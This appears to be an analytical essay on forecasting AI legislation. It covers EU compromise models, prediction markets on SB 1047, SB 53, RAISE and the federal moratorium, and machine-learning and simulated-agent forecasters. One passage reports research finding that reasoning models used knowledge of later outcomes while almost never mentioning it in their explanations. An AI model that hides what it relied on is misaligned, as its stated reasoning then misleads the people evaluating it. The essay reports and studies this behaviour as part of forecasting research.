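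His newer model adds each participant's resolve, or how firmly it sticks to its position. On the nine EU issues with data on resolve, the model's average error was 8.9 points, compared with 11.8 for the weighted average. On all 162 issues, without that data, the model's error was 22.8 and the weighted average's was 22.5. He argues that the EU is too cooperative to be a fair test of a model about coercion. On the 37 issues where the EU had no earlier policy to fall back on, his new model did slightly better than the weighted average, with errors of 16.9 and 19.4 points. The rules for general-purpose AI models probably belong in that group. But the errors varied so much from issue to issue that a gap of 2.5 points means little.

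Models that focus on formal rules, as Krehbiel's and Tsebelis's do, have also predicted EU outcomes less accurately than the compromise model. One critic blamed errors in the data, but *Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error* disputes that explanation.

### An illustrative forecast for general-purpose models

The following positions are invented to show how the compromise model works. Let 0 stand for purely voluntary codes, which France, Germany and Italy wanted in November 2023, and 100 for Parliament's binding rules on all foundation models. Put the Council at 20, the Commission, which was offering a weakened version of the binding rules, at 60, and Parliament at 100. If all three have the same power and care equally, the forecast is

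$$\frac{20+60+100}{3}=60$$

If the Council's weight doubles, it becomes

$$\frac{2\times20+60+100}{4}=50$$

Researchers have also estimated the institutions' relative power, but their estimates differ. The experts whom Arregui Moreno cites gave the Council 100, the Commission 95 and Parliament 87, which produces a forecast of 58. An index based on formal voting rights gives them 100, 0 and 45, which produces a forecast of 45. The forecast also depends on the Council's position. The model treats the Council as a single participant at 20, but Spain's compromise proposal that autumn had included binding rules. If that proposal represents the Council and belongs at 50, the forecast with equal weights is 70.

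The final Act put binding duties on every maker of a general-purpose model and heavier duties on makers of the most powerful ones. That is probably between 50 and 75 on this scale, so most of these forecasts look accurate, but a guess of "somewhere in the middle" would have done as well. The average error for laws passed under the same procedure is 27 points, so a forecast of 60 is compatible with anything from 33 to 87.

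The average also doesn't capture the dispute between the two sides, which was over whether the rules would be binding at all. On issues like this, with only two possible outcomes, the compromise model's error was 38 points. Readers can't tell from a forecast of 60 which outcome to expect, because it doesn't mean a 60% probability.

### What a forecaster could have known in time

| Input | SB 1047 | Moratorium | EU rules for general-purpose models |
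|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | Known from the start | 51 or 60, depending on the parliamentarian's ruling | Known from the start |
| Position of the pivot | Hints in Newsom's May 2024 speech | Blackburn changed her position in the last days | A leaked paper showed three governments' views weeks before the deal |
| Power and salience | Not needed | Not needed | No published figures |

For the EU, a researcher could have interviewed negotiators in November 2023 and had numbers before the final talks, but the numbers might have been poor. Golub reports that when researchers asked experts to rate Parliament's power on laws like the AI Act from 0 to 100, the answers ranged from 44 to 100. For Luxembourg's power in general, they ranged from 0 to 95. Golub then used a computer to find the power scores that best predicted the known outcomes. For laws passed under the AI Act's procedure, this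 cut the average error from 27.3 to 19.4 points, but the best scores gave France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom no power at all. Those scores are hard to believe, which suggests that the search was partly fitting chance patterns in the data.

In April 2021, a forecaster could have used perfect interviews to place everyone correctly on a scale of positions on the high-risk rules and still missed the dispute that nearly ended the negotiations. That dispute was over general-purpose models, which the proposal did not yet cover.

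Adding a second policy issue also undermines the theory itself, because there may no longer be a median position that beats every alternative. Suppose three equal groups are choosing between rules for AI models, limits on police use of AI, and no law. The first group ranks them in that order. The second prefers police limits, then no law, then model rules. The third prefers no law, then model rules, then police limits. Model rules beat police limits by two groups to one, police limits beat no law, and no law beats model rules, so the result depends on who decides the order of the votes. Tsebelis thinks a two-chamber legislature is quite unlikely to decide on only one dimension.

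Negotiators can also make trades when a bill covers two issues. In the AI Act, Parliament won on the main question about foundation models, while governments got their exceptions for police use of facial recognition. The exchange model describes this kind of bargain, but negotiators could have reached the same text by settling each issue separately.

The same problem arose in the US with the moratorium. A forecaster with the right theory and the best available ideology scores would have picked moderates such as Susan Collins of Maine and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as the Republicans most likely to join the Democrats. But the Republicans who publicly led the resistance were Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Blackburn, none of them a moderate. Their reasons ranged from distrust of technology companies to concern for Tennessee's musicians, and had little to do with being moderate.

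## How accurate were forecasters and prediction markets?

In September 2024 SB 1047 depended on Newsom, and forecasters couldn't use models of bargaining to predict what he would do. Other people weighed the news and estimated a probability, often by betting. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 costs 26 cents, traders as a group put the chance at roughly 26%. Many of the markets on AI bills were on Manifold, a site that mostly uses play money. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open combine people's probability estimates without any trading.

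### Traders and the veto of SB 1047

By September 20, 2024, ten days before Newsom's deadline, traders in Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put the chance of a veto at 77%, a signature at 17%, and the bill becoming law unsigned at 6%. Other markets on the site had similar odds. The chance of a veto was 75% in one, and the chance of the bill becoming law was 26% in another and 23% in a copy of a Metaculus question.

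Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, so the 26% forecast has a Brier score (lower is better) of $0.26^2 = 0.068$. Someone who relied on a veto rate of 15% would have given the bill an 85% chance of avoiding a veto and scored $0.85^2 = 0.72$, almost three times the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

The 15% figure was sound. *Some Stats on 2024 Gubernatorial Bill Actions* (Micheli, 2024) reports that Newsom vetoed 189 of the 1,206 bills he received in 2024, or 15.7%, and gives a ten-year average of 15%. California Globe puts the average over 32 years at 15.8%. The rate varies, though. LAist's *Gavin Newsom vetoed 1 of every 5 bills in front of him* (2024) reports that he vetoed fewer than 8% in 2021, and about 18% of the bills he acted on after the legislature adjourned in 2024.

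Newsom's delay in acting on SB 1047 was little evidence that he would veto it. A few days before the deadline, he had vetoed 102 of the 526 bills he had acted on since adjournment (19%) and had 465 left, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Gavin Newsom is vetoing one of every five bills, here's why* (2024). LAist's final count of 183 vetoes implies that he vetoed about 81 of those 465, or 17%, which is slightly lower than the earlier rate. Even a forecaster who gave SB 1047 a 20% chance of being vetoed would have received a Brier score of 0.64, because Newsom vetoed it.

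### What the traders knew

The 15% veto rate covers all bills, most of which are uncontested. In an online discussion after the Assembly vote, *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one participant cited that rate and asked why the market's estimate was so much higher. Another answered that a veto was about 80% likely, because Newsom wanted to be president and would not want to anger Nancy Pelosi or the technology companies. A third believed Pelosi had never before spoken out against a state bill by a California Democrat. Someone else guessed that few bills on Newsom's desk had drawn as many Democratic no votes, and put the chance of a veto at 60%.

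All of this was public, and it made SB 1047 unlike the average bill. The participants did not mention Newsom's September remarks about the bill's chilling effect. If he made them after the discussion, they could explain why the market's probability of a veto rose from about 50% to at least 75%.

A narrower base rate, the veto rate for narrowly passed bills, might also have helped forecasters. CalMatters counted only 19 bills, including SB 1047, that Newsom vetoed that year after they passed with two-thirds of the vote or less in at least one house. Calculating the rate would also require the number of such bills he signed.

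Adam Kovacevich of the industry group Chamber of Progress correctly predicted the veto in Pluribus News. However, a lobbyist who wants a veto has good reason to call it likely, and Kovacevich gave no probability that could be scored.

*Why didn't industry succeed in killing SB1047 [so far]?*, a post from before the veto, says that in 2022 its writer would have expected a bill with such opponents to die within its first three committees. SB 1047 passed its first three without a no vote, and its opponents won only later, when it was vetoed. The post suggests several reasons for the bill's early progress, including that companies had paid little attention at first. This forecast can't be scored either, because the writer was recalling what they would have said, but many people who follow technology lobbying would probably have said the same.

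### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year later, the veto rate predicted the outcome better than the market did. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* covered any such bill, and SB 53 was the obvious candidate. The price was 51% on January 31, when SB 53 was only a statement of intent, and 47% on June 8. It was 52% on September 13, as the session was ending and after Anthropic had endorsed the bill. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29. He vetoed 13.4% of bills that year, according to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*. A forecast based on that rate would have had a Brier score of 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the September 13 price.

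Only 13 people had traded in the market by mid-September. The price hardly moved as the bill went from a statement of intent to nearly passing, probably because almost nobody was following the market.

Named observers did better, but their forecasts were too vague to score. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, saw a strong chance that Newsom would sign the bill, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. Transformer's headline, that the bill "might stand a chance", was consistent with either a signature or a veto.

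Manifold hosted two markets on New York's RAISE Act. *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* (2025) covered how far the bill would get, and *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?* (2025) covered only whether the governor would sign it by the end of the year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025.

| Date in 2025 | Market | Chance of becoming law | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
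| August 2 | Status | 63% | 0.14 |
| October 30 | Signature | 60% | 0.16 |
| December 6 | Status | 70% | 0.09 |
| December 8 | Both | 80% | 0.04 |
| December 15 | Signature | 49% | 0.26 |
| December 16 | Status | 43% | 0.32 |

Forecasts usually improve as the deadline approaches, but these got much worse in the last two weeks. The likely cause was Axios's December 11 report on Hochul's SB 53-style rewrite. That day the status market's creator ruled that a near-verbatim copy of SB 53 would not count as the RAISE Act. The ruling can't explain the whole fall, because the signature market had no such rule and fell about as far. In the status market, traders also put 57% on the bill stalling after the legislature had approved it, and under 1% on the answer the creator had assigned to a copy of SB 53. They seem to have feared a veto or a delay into January. That fear was reasonable even though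 the forecasts scored badly, since Hochul reportedly did threaten a veto.

Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) stood at 58.8% at one point, up almost 28 points in a day. The question opened on November 28. The site shows weekly changes for older questions but showed only the daily change for this one, so the figure probably dates from the first week, before anyone reported Hochul's rewrite. One or two new forecasters can easily move a new question that far. The 58.8% forecast scores 0.17, while the previous day's 31% would have scored 0.47.

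None of these questions covered how much of the bill would survive. The status market would pay out even for a badly weakened law, unless it was fundamentally different. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, posted in early December, tried to work out whether Hochul would rewrite the bill, but declined to give a probability. The available estimates of how often she amended bills were one in seven and one in three, and neither separated small corrections from major rewrites. By then, how much she would change the bill was the more important question to forecast, because industry groups and the bill's sponsors were fighting over the text.

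### Congress, the courts and Brussels

In June 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he did not expect the final budget bill to include the moratorium on state AI laws, according to IAPP's *Further doubt cast over viability of proposed US state-level AI law moratorium*. He was right, although a vice president's doubts can also make a provision's removal more likely. Some traders in Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025) also bet that the moratorium would fail, arguing that the Senate's budget rules would keep it out. The parliamentarian allowed it, but 99 senators then voted to remove it. These traders predicted the outcome correctly, but the reason they gave was wrong, and a score based only on the outcome would not show that.

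The forecasting sites' figures for the moratorium can't be scored fairly because both seem to date from after the vote. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) shows 3%. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025), which opened only the day before the vote, shows 0.1%.

The EU forecasts have a similar problem. On Schoenegger's (2021) Metaculus question, *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, the final estimate was May 30, 2024, nine days later than the actual date, but by the end forecasters could look up the legislative calendar. Beck, Aldred and Morrison (2023) asked about the relevant dispute in *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, a few weeks before France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules. The crowd's final answer was 99%, but the question closed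 in July 2024, months after the text was public. A better test would be the crowd's forecast from late November 2023, when the talks were in trouble.

Forecasters in Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) ended at a 16% chance that the Act would appear in the EU's official journal before May 25, 2024. It didn't, so they scored 0.03. The question tested knowledge of EU procedure more than of politics, since negotiators had already reached a deal.

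The annual State of AI Report predicted that President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump signed an order in December 2025. State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation* acknowledges that the order has lawyers challenge state laws but doesn't ban them, and that the prediction about the Supreme Court remains open. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's *SOAI#10* still saw an 82% chance that the report would mark its own prediction correct, which partly reflected how generous they expected the grading to be.

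The worst forecast may be Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025), which in February 2026 gave a 72% chance that a judge would block at least part of SB 53 by October 10. The law was still in force in December. If no court blocked any part of it by the deadline, the forecast scores 0.52.

Forecasters have mostly been right to doubt that Congress would act. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, the final forecast for a federal law regulating AI in 2025 was 1%, and none passed. Several questions about 2026 are still open in early December:

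| Event | Date of forecast | Chance | Score if it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law overriding state AI laws by January 3, 2027 | November 24, 2025 | 38% | 0.14 |
| The same | March 24, 2026 | 24% | 0.06 |
| Federal AI safety bill enacted before 2027 | May 30, 2026 | 13% | 0.02 |
| Federal AI safety law or executive order in 2026 | July 2026 | 21% | 0.04 |

The two preemption forecasts come from Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025). *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) reports the 13% from Polymarket, where traders bet real money. The 21% comes from Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* and may be higher because an executive order would also count.

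### Too few questions and too few traders

The latest dated Manifold prices for the three state bills were 26% for SB 1047, 52% for a California safety bill in 2025 and 43% for RAISE. Their average Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). Giving every bill an 85% chance of being signed, on the assumption that New York's governor vetoes about as often as California's, would have averaged 0.26, so the traders look slightly better. Using the RAISE price from ten days earlier improves their average to 0.13. With the latest prices but without SB 1047, the 85% rule scores much better than the traders, 0.02 to 0.28. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the traders would have scored 0.55 on it and the rule 0.02.

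Three bills are too few to show who forecasts better. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's expected advantage in Brier score is 0.01 per question, but luck typically shifts the gap on a question by about 0.09. It would take roughly 340 unrelated questions for the expected lead to be twice the random error in the average gap. AI bills are also related to each other, since Hochul borrowed her text from the law Newsom had signed, and one Congress will decide all the open federal questions.

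Few people traded on most of these bills. Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill* records 519 traders and $554,000 of trading on Polymarket. The site's presidential election market had reached $910 million by mid-September 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024). The market on federal preemption had six traders when its price was 38%. By contrast, 820 people had answered the Metaculus question about 2026.

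In a small market, one person can move the price. A trader in the market on whether RAISE would be signed once moved it without any news, explaining that the year was nearly over and admitting to not knowing the details. Bets that don't match a trader's actual forecast can also distort prices. The person who put the chance of Newsom's veto at 60% had bet on it much more heavily than that estimate justified, as an "emotional hedge", so that a veto would bring some winnings.

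Traders also argued about what they were betting on. Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025) had 100 traders, and its creator had to decide during the Senate fight whether a financial penalty counted as a moratorium. The creator decided that $500 million per state did not count but $40 billion might. Traders in Manifold's *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law* (2024) could not agree whether the original text, with its supposed "kill switch", had ever required developers to shut down other people's copies of their models. After Hochul signed RAISE, the status market's creator sold a large bet against the bill to avoid a conflict of interest, then asked two AI models whether the final text was still the same bill and got a yes from both.

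### Three questions about coalitions

Nearly all of these forecasts concern whether a measure would become law. One Manifold market asked who would publicly comment on SB 1047, but a comment can support a bill or oppose it. Forecasters have therefore left almost no record of whether they could have named the members of each side. Questions about sides are harder to write, because groups can ask for amendments or say nothing, and a bill's text keeps changing. A forecasting site could still open these three in January 2027:

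1. **What position will OpenAI take on the first federal bill of 2027 that both sets safety duties for frontier developers and overrides some state AI laws?** The answers are support, support if amended, oppose (including "oppose unless amended") and no public position. The judge uses OpenAI's own published statements, letters and testimony from the 60 days after the bill's introduction, and the latest one counts. Statements by employees and trade associations don't. The question is void if nobody introduces such a bill by June 30.

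2. **Will the AFL-CIO and Americans for Responsible Innovation take the same side on that bill?** The answer is yes if both support or both oppose the version before the first committee that votes on it, judging by their own statements up to that day. Conditional positions count toward the side they lean to. If either group takes no position, the answer is no. If no committee votes by December 31, the question is void.

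3. **Will at least a quarter of the initial opponents drop their opposition to the first California bill of 2027 that amends SB 53 and gets a committee hearing?** The judge compares the organizations listed as opposed in the first committee analysis with those in the last official analysis published before the legislature adjourns for the year. "Oppose unless amended" counts as opposition in both. The question is void if the first list has fewer than eight names.

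The first question tests a single position, the second tests whether two groups belong together, and the third tests whether a coalition holds. The AFL-CIO and Americans for Responsible Innovation are a useful pair because a preemption clause could unite or split them. Both would have reason to object to a clause that overrode state rules on both employers and frontier developers, but a clause limited to frontier developers might bother only Americans for Responsible Innovation.

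A site can score the first question, which has four possible answers, by adding up the squared errors across the answers. Someone who gives each answer 25% gets 0.75. The site could also ask the question about 20 organizations, which would produce results much sooner than waiting for 20 bills. It would have to treat those answers as related, since a single amendment can change several groups' positions at once.

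## Can machine-learning models predict a bill's fate and its supporters?

Human forecasters have made predictions about only a few AI bills, and have rarely predicted who would take which side. Software can forecast every bill and every group on the same day, so researchers can test it on thousands of past cases. It predicts fairly well how legislators will vote, and somewhat less well which newly introduced bills will become law. Researchers know little about how well it predicts which groups will support a bill, because they have usually tested it on other questions.

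### Which bills become law

Nay (2016), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, used a model to estimate the chance that each bill in the US Congress would become law. The test covered 68,863 bills from 2001 to 2015, about 4% of which became law. For each two-year Congress, Nay trained the model only on earlier ones. The model compared every sentence of a new bill with the wording of past bills that had become law and those that had not, then averaged the results. It combined that average with facts such as the sponsor's party and the number of cosponsors.

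Predicting that every bill will fail is correct for 96% of these bills, so Nay used measures such as the Brier score, where lower is better. Predicting the historical success rate for every bill scored 0.035. The model scored 0.029 using each bill as introduced and 0.021 using its latest version, improvements of 17% and 40%.

A forecaster could not have achieved the 0.021 figure on the day the bills were introduced. The text of 87% of the bills never changed because they went no further, so a revised text is itself a sign of progress. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law, began as a short bill about housing taxes for members of the armed forces. Nay's model gave it a 23% chance of becoming law at that stage and 60% once it had grown to 906 pages. At introduction, facts about the sponsor and committee predicted success better than the wording did. The wording of SB 53 would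 have been little help in January 2025, when the bill only stated an intent to legislate.

### Simulated legislators

Some newer methods have a language model simulate each legislator. *Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) used profiles of 432 US House members, including each member's party, district, sponsored bills and 20 past votes. For each bill, the model considered what the member would think best and what the district's voters and party leaders would want. It predicted the leaders' votes first, then took those predictions as input when predicting the other members' votes. On votes in the two Congresses that began in 2021 and 2023, the version using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was correct about 92% of the time. The best older method scored between 87% and 92%, depending on how much past data it had.

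Party alone predicts most votes, but the study did not include a simple party rule as a comparison. In California's Assembly, a rule that Democrats vote yes and Republicans vote no would have correctly predicted the votes of 55 of the 64 members who voted on SB 1047, or 86%. A simulation is useful only if it can correctly predict some of the nine votes that this rule gets wrong.

The model's training data may also have included information about the votes. To check, Li, Gong and Jiang replaced members' names and bill numbers with random numbers, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. Swapping the names of members with opposing views lowered it by less than two points. The predictions therefore seem to have depended mainly on the profiles. But the bills were still recognizable, and the profiles drew on Wikipedia pages from March 2024, which may describe things members did after the votes.

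Results vary a lot with the model and the data. In *Enhancing LLMs in Predictive Political QA with Semi-Structured Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried the same method with much smaller models on a different set of votes. It scored 42 to 44 out of 100, where coin tosses would score at most about 50. Their own method, which also learns from who votes with whom, scored 44 to 56.

Newer models do not remove the problem. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had many models, including GPT 5.4, vote on 1,221 measures as an unnamed member of the House. The models' votes spanned nearly the whole distance between the two parties. If a profile contains little about a legislator's views on AI, the forecast may depend heavily on which model the researcher chose.

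### PolicyCast and the 99 bills

The test closest to AI legislation is PolicyCast, which Le and colleagues built from 1,260 AI policies, including bills, regulations and national strategies, and 711 published expert analyses. Models predict whether a policy will pass, which groups it will affect, and whether it will benefit or harm them. They are supposed to be given only evidence from before the decision, such as the policy's text and earlier events.

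Le and colleagues scored predictions of passage by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that a model predicts correctly. Suppose two of ten bills pass. A model that predicts all ten will fail is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. A model that correctly predicts one of the passes and seven of the failures is also right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is (0.5 + 0.875)/2 = 0.69.

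The passage test used 99 bills, of which 38 had become law:

| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only whether the bill was a US federal one | 0.86 |
| The bill's text | 0.80 |
| The text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Eight role-playing agents, whose views the model then combined | 0.96 |

The federal rule does well because Congress rarely passes AI bills. Of the 558 such bills that Le and colleagues found across six Congresses, 14 became law. But the rule makes the same prediction for every California bill, so it would score 0.5 on California bills alone. The models given the bills' text should at least have matched the rule, since the text usually shows which legislature is considering the bill.

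Including earlier events raised the score to 0.89, and the whole gain came from the minority of bills with recorded events. Some of the gain may reflect hindsight. When researchers checked the events for 50 policies, they found supporting quotations for 289 of them, but the quotations for 229 of those events came from analyses published after the date of the bill. The events may well have happened before the bill, but an analyst who knows that a bill passed will tend to mention the events that explain why.

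The 0.96 is even harder to trust because the models' training data could have included most of the results. The 99 bills also came from a list of 173 proposals, and some tests have incomplete records of which bills and models were included.

### Why a small model beat larger ones

Finding the affected groups requires a different measure, F1, which combines precision (the share of the named groups that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct groups that the model named):

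$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If a bill affects four of ten groups and a model names five, three of them correctly, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67. Naming all ten groups gives perfect recall but an F1 of 0.57. Le and colleagues scored predictions of benefit and harm by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. If six groups benefit and four are harmed, a model that always predicts "benefit" is right 60% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 0.38.

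They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on policies from before 2024 and tested it on later ones. The larger models got only written instructions, or prompts. These were the scores for 12 broad categories of groups:

| Model | Which groups are affected (F1) | Benefit or harm (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning | 0.62 | 0.85 |
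| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Qwen2.5-72B, which is about ten times as large, named too many groups. It found 90% of the affected groups, but its F1 score implies that only about a quarter of the groups it named were correct. The small model had been given hundreds of labelled examples and had probably learned how much a policy must matter to a group for that group to be labelled as affected.

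The fine-tuned model has real skill, but part of its performance comes from learning the labelers' patterns. The labels came partly from people and partly from automatic methods, and a few recurring bills appeared in both the training and test sets. For individual organizations, where people had researched the labels, fine-tuning raised the macro-F1 for benefit and harm only from 0.61 to 0.69.

### One prompt or many agents?

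Le and colleagues found that asking one model about every interest group in a single prompt worked better than giving each group, such as a company or union, its own simulated agent. They tested both methods on 34 types of group and 153 policies. The single prompt did better with all three models tested, with a macro-F1 for benefit and harm between 0.71 and 0.77, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for separate agents. They attribute this to the model seeing the other groups too, which helps it judge each group's stake. Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own hardly changed the scores, and 20 rounds of messages brought no consistent improvement.

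Models did better in eight of nine settings when given 16 labelled examples of how earlier policies had affected particular groups. Longer descriptions of what each group wants and fears had mixed effects, and lowered one model's score from 0.61 to 0.45. Past behavior seems more useful to a model than a description of someone's interests, which is consistent with the success of the simulated House members, whose profiles contained real votes.

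The agents' behavior was also poor evidence of who could persuade whom. In 121 replayed cases, an agent adopted a given action 6% of the time when nobody suggested it, 36% of the time after a partner's full sales pitch, and 40% of the time when the action was listed as an option without any argument.

### Partners who never formed a partnership

In PolicyCast's coalition test, fine-tuned agents made 74 proposals to work together on 15 policies. Fourteen of these were mutual, forming seven pairs in which each agent had independently chosen the other. The same model produced nine pairs before fine-tuning. Neither count measures accuracy, because there was no complete list of real alliances to compare the pairs with.

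One pair was Nvidia and Microsoft, whose agents proposed a partnership to supply computing for a 2024 federal pilot program that gives researchers access to AI resources. Six companies actually made separate commitments to the program, including $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft. The agents had correctly identified two participants but invented a deal between them. This would be a minor mistake in a forecast of who will back the same bill, since a coalition's members need not coordinate, but it would matter to someone trying to predict joint lobbying.

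The instructions also strongly affected which coalitions formed. In a simulation of the 2022 US controls on chip exports, none of 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese members. When the researchers told agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did.

### Losing from a bill and opposing it

Even a perfect prediction of how a bill would benefit or harm a group would not reveal the group's public position. PolicyCast's prompts count costs, liability and restrictions as harm, so by that measure SB 53 harms Anthropic, which endorsed it. SB 1047 would have done almost nothing for SAG-AFTRA's members, but the union asked Newsom to sign it. A model that treated harm as opposition would wrongly list Anthropic as an opponent of SB 53 and miss SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047.

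Other research predicts whether a group has a reason to get involved. *Which bills are lobbied?* (Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma, 2020) predicted whether a federal bill would attract any lobbying and was right 78% of the time, and 88% of the time for heavily lobbied bills. Hazy Research's *corporate_lobbying* is a set of 500 test questions about whether a bill is relevant to a particular company. Both could help a forecaster decide which groups to watch, but neither predicts which side those groups will take.

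*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale et al., 2026) came closer to testing whether models can anticipate what groups will say. US agencies must usually publish a draft regulation and invite comments before adopting it. DOCKET contains 42.3 million of these comments, from 2016 to 2026. Spangher and colleagues asked models how 558 draft regulations on many subjects should change, then compared the answers with real comments. Only 18% to 30% of the points in a model's answers, depending on the model, matched one that a real commenter had made.

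Outright opposition to a proposal made up 5% of the models' points, compared with 30% of people's, and most of the models' points were requests for modifications. A forecaster relying on the models might have expected the California Chamber of Commerce to ask for changes to SB 1047, when the Chamber wanted to defeat the whole bill. The models' points also agreed less with those of labor unions than with those of most other groups. About three-quarters of the unions' points concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'.

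Telling a model to write as a union, a company or another kind of commenter changed the share of matching points by at most 2.2 percentage points. Giving GPT-5 facts taken from comments on other regulations raised its share from 18% to 25%. Spangher and colleagues conclude that a lack of information limited the models more than a lack of instructions, which agrees with PolicyCast's results on labelled examples. The test may understate what models can do, because the basic prompt asked for suggestions, not a prediction of what others would say.

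### Models that already know the result

SB 1047 would be a nearly useless test of a recent model's forecasting ability, because the model's training data almost certainly covers the veto. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to tell a model to ignore later events, using nine models and 477 forecasting questions. The models did much better on questions resolved before their training ended than on later ones. The instruction removed only 48% of that advantage overall, and 33% on questions about politics and geopolitics.

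Harder questions do not seem to explain the gap. On the same questions from late 2024, GPT-5.1, whose training data ended before the results, had a Brier score of 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ended later, scored 0.136, although it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions too recent for either model's training data.

Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably show whether it used knowledge of later events. Models trained to reason at length did not mention later events in about 99% of their explanations, but they had a larger unexplained advantage than the other models. Stated cutoff dates are also unreliable. One version of GPT-3.5 had a stated cutoff of September 2021, but when Le and colleagues asked it six questions about events from 2023 onward, four of its answers contained a term specific to the outcome.

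### A clean test on bills introduced in 2027

A test on future bills avoids this problem. Before January, the organizers would choose the legislatures, a keyword rule for finding AI bills, and perhaps 30 organizations that had taken positions on earlier AI bills. They would include every bill that matched the rule.

The day after a bill is introduced, every model would receive the same file, containing the bill's text, sponsors and committee, and each organization's past positions. The models would have no web access. The organizers would date and seal the forecasts and record the exact version of each model, since companies sometimes update models without renaming them. They would exclude any organization that the bill's author had already named as a backer, because its position would already be known. Human forecasters could also enter, using the same file.

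| Forecast | Simple rule to beat | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bill becomes law | Past rate for AI bills in that legislature | Official status |
| A group takes a position | How often it did so on similar bills | Letters, testimony and committee analyses |
| The group's side | Its side on the last similar bill | The same documents |
| Two groups take the same side | How often they agreed before | The groups' final positions |

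Hall and colleagues' method for sorting groups could supply the rule for pairs in the states they cover. For single positions, figures from UHERO, the University of Hawaii's economic research organization, provide a useful standard. In Hawaii's 2025 session, 63% of the positions that organizations filed were support, 17% were opposition and the rest were comments. Always predicting those three probabilities would give a Brier score of about 0.53, with squared errors summed across the three answers, compared with 0.67 for giving each answer a third. A model that scored 0.55 would beat the equal split but show no skill beyond knowing the overall rates.

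Two people should classify the actual positions without seeing the forecasts. They need clear rules, because PolicyCast's two annotators agreed on only 72% of cases when they could choose benefit, harm, neutral or uncertain. Those annotators agreed on 95% of the cases where both chose benefit or harm. "Oppose unless amended" would need its own category.

Most bills that fail will do so because legislators don't act on them. *AI Watermarking* (2026) examined 43 measures on labelling AI content, including the EU AI Act, and found that seven had become law and most of the others had expired at the end of a session. The organizers should count expired bills as failures. They would learn groups' positions much sooner than they would learn some bills' outcomes, because Congress and California's legislature work in two-year sessions, and a bill introduced in 2027 can survive until late 2028.

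A test with 200 bills and 30 organizations would produce 6,000 forecasts of positions, but far fewer independent ones. The most interesting cases would be those where a group's record would have led to a wrong forecast, as when OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and then took no public position on SB 53. The organizers should still score every case, because if they scored only these, a model could win by always predicting that a group would change its position.
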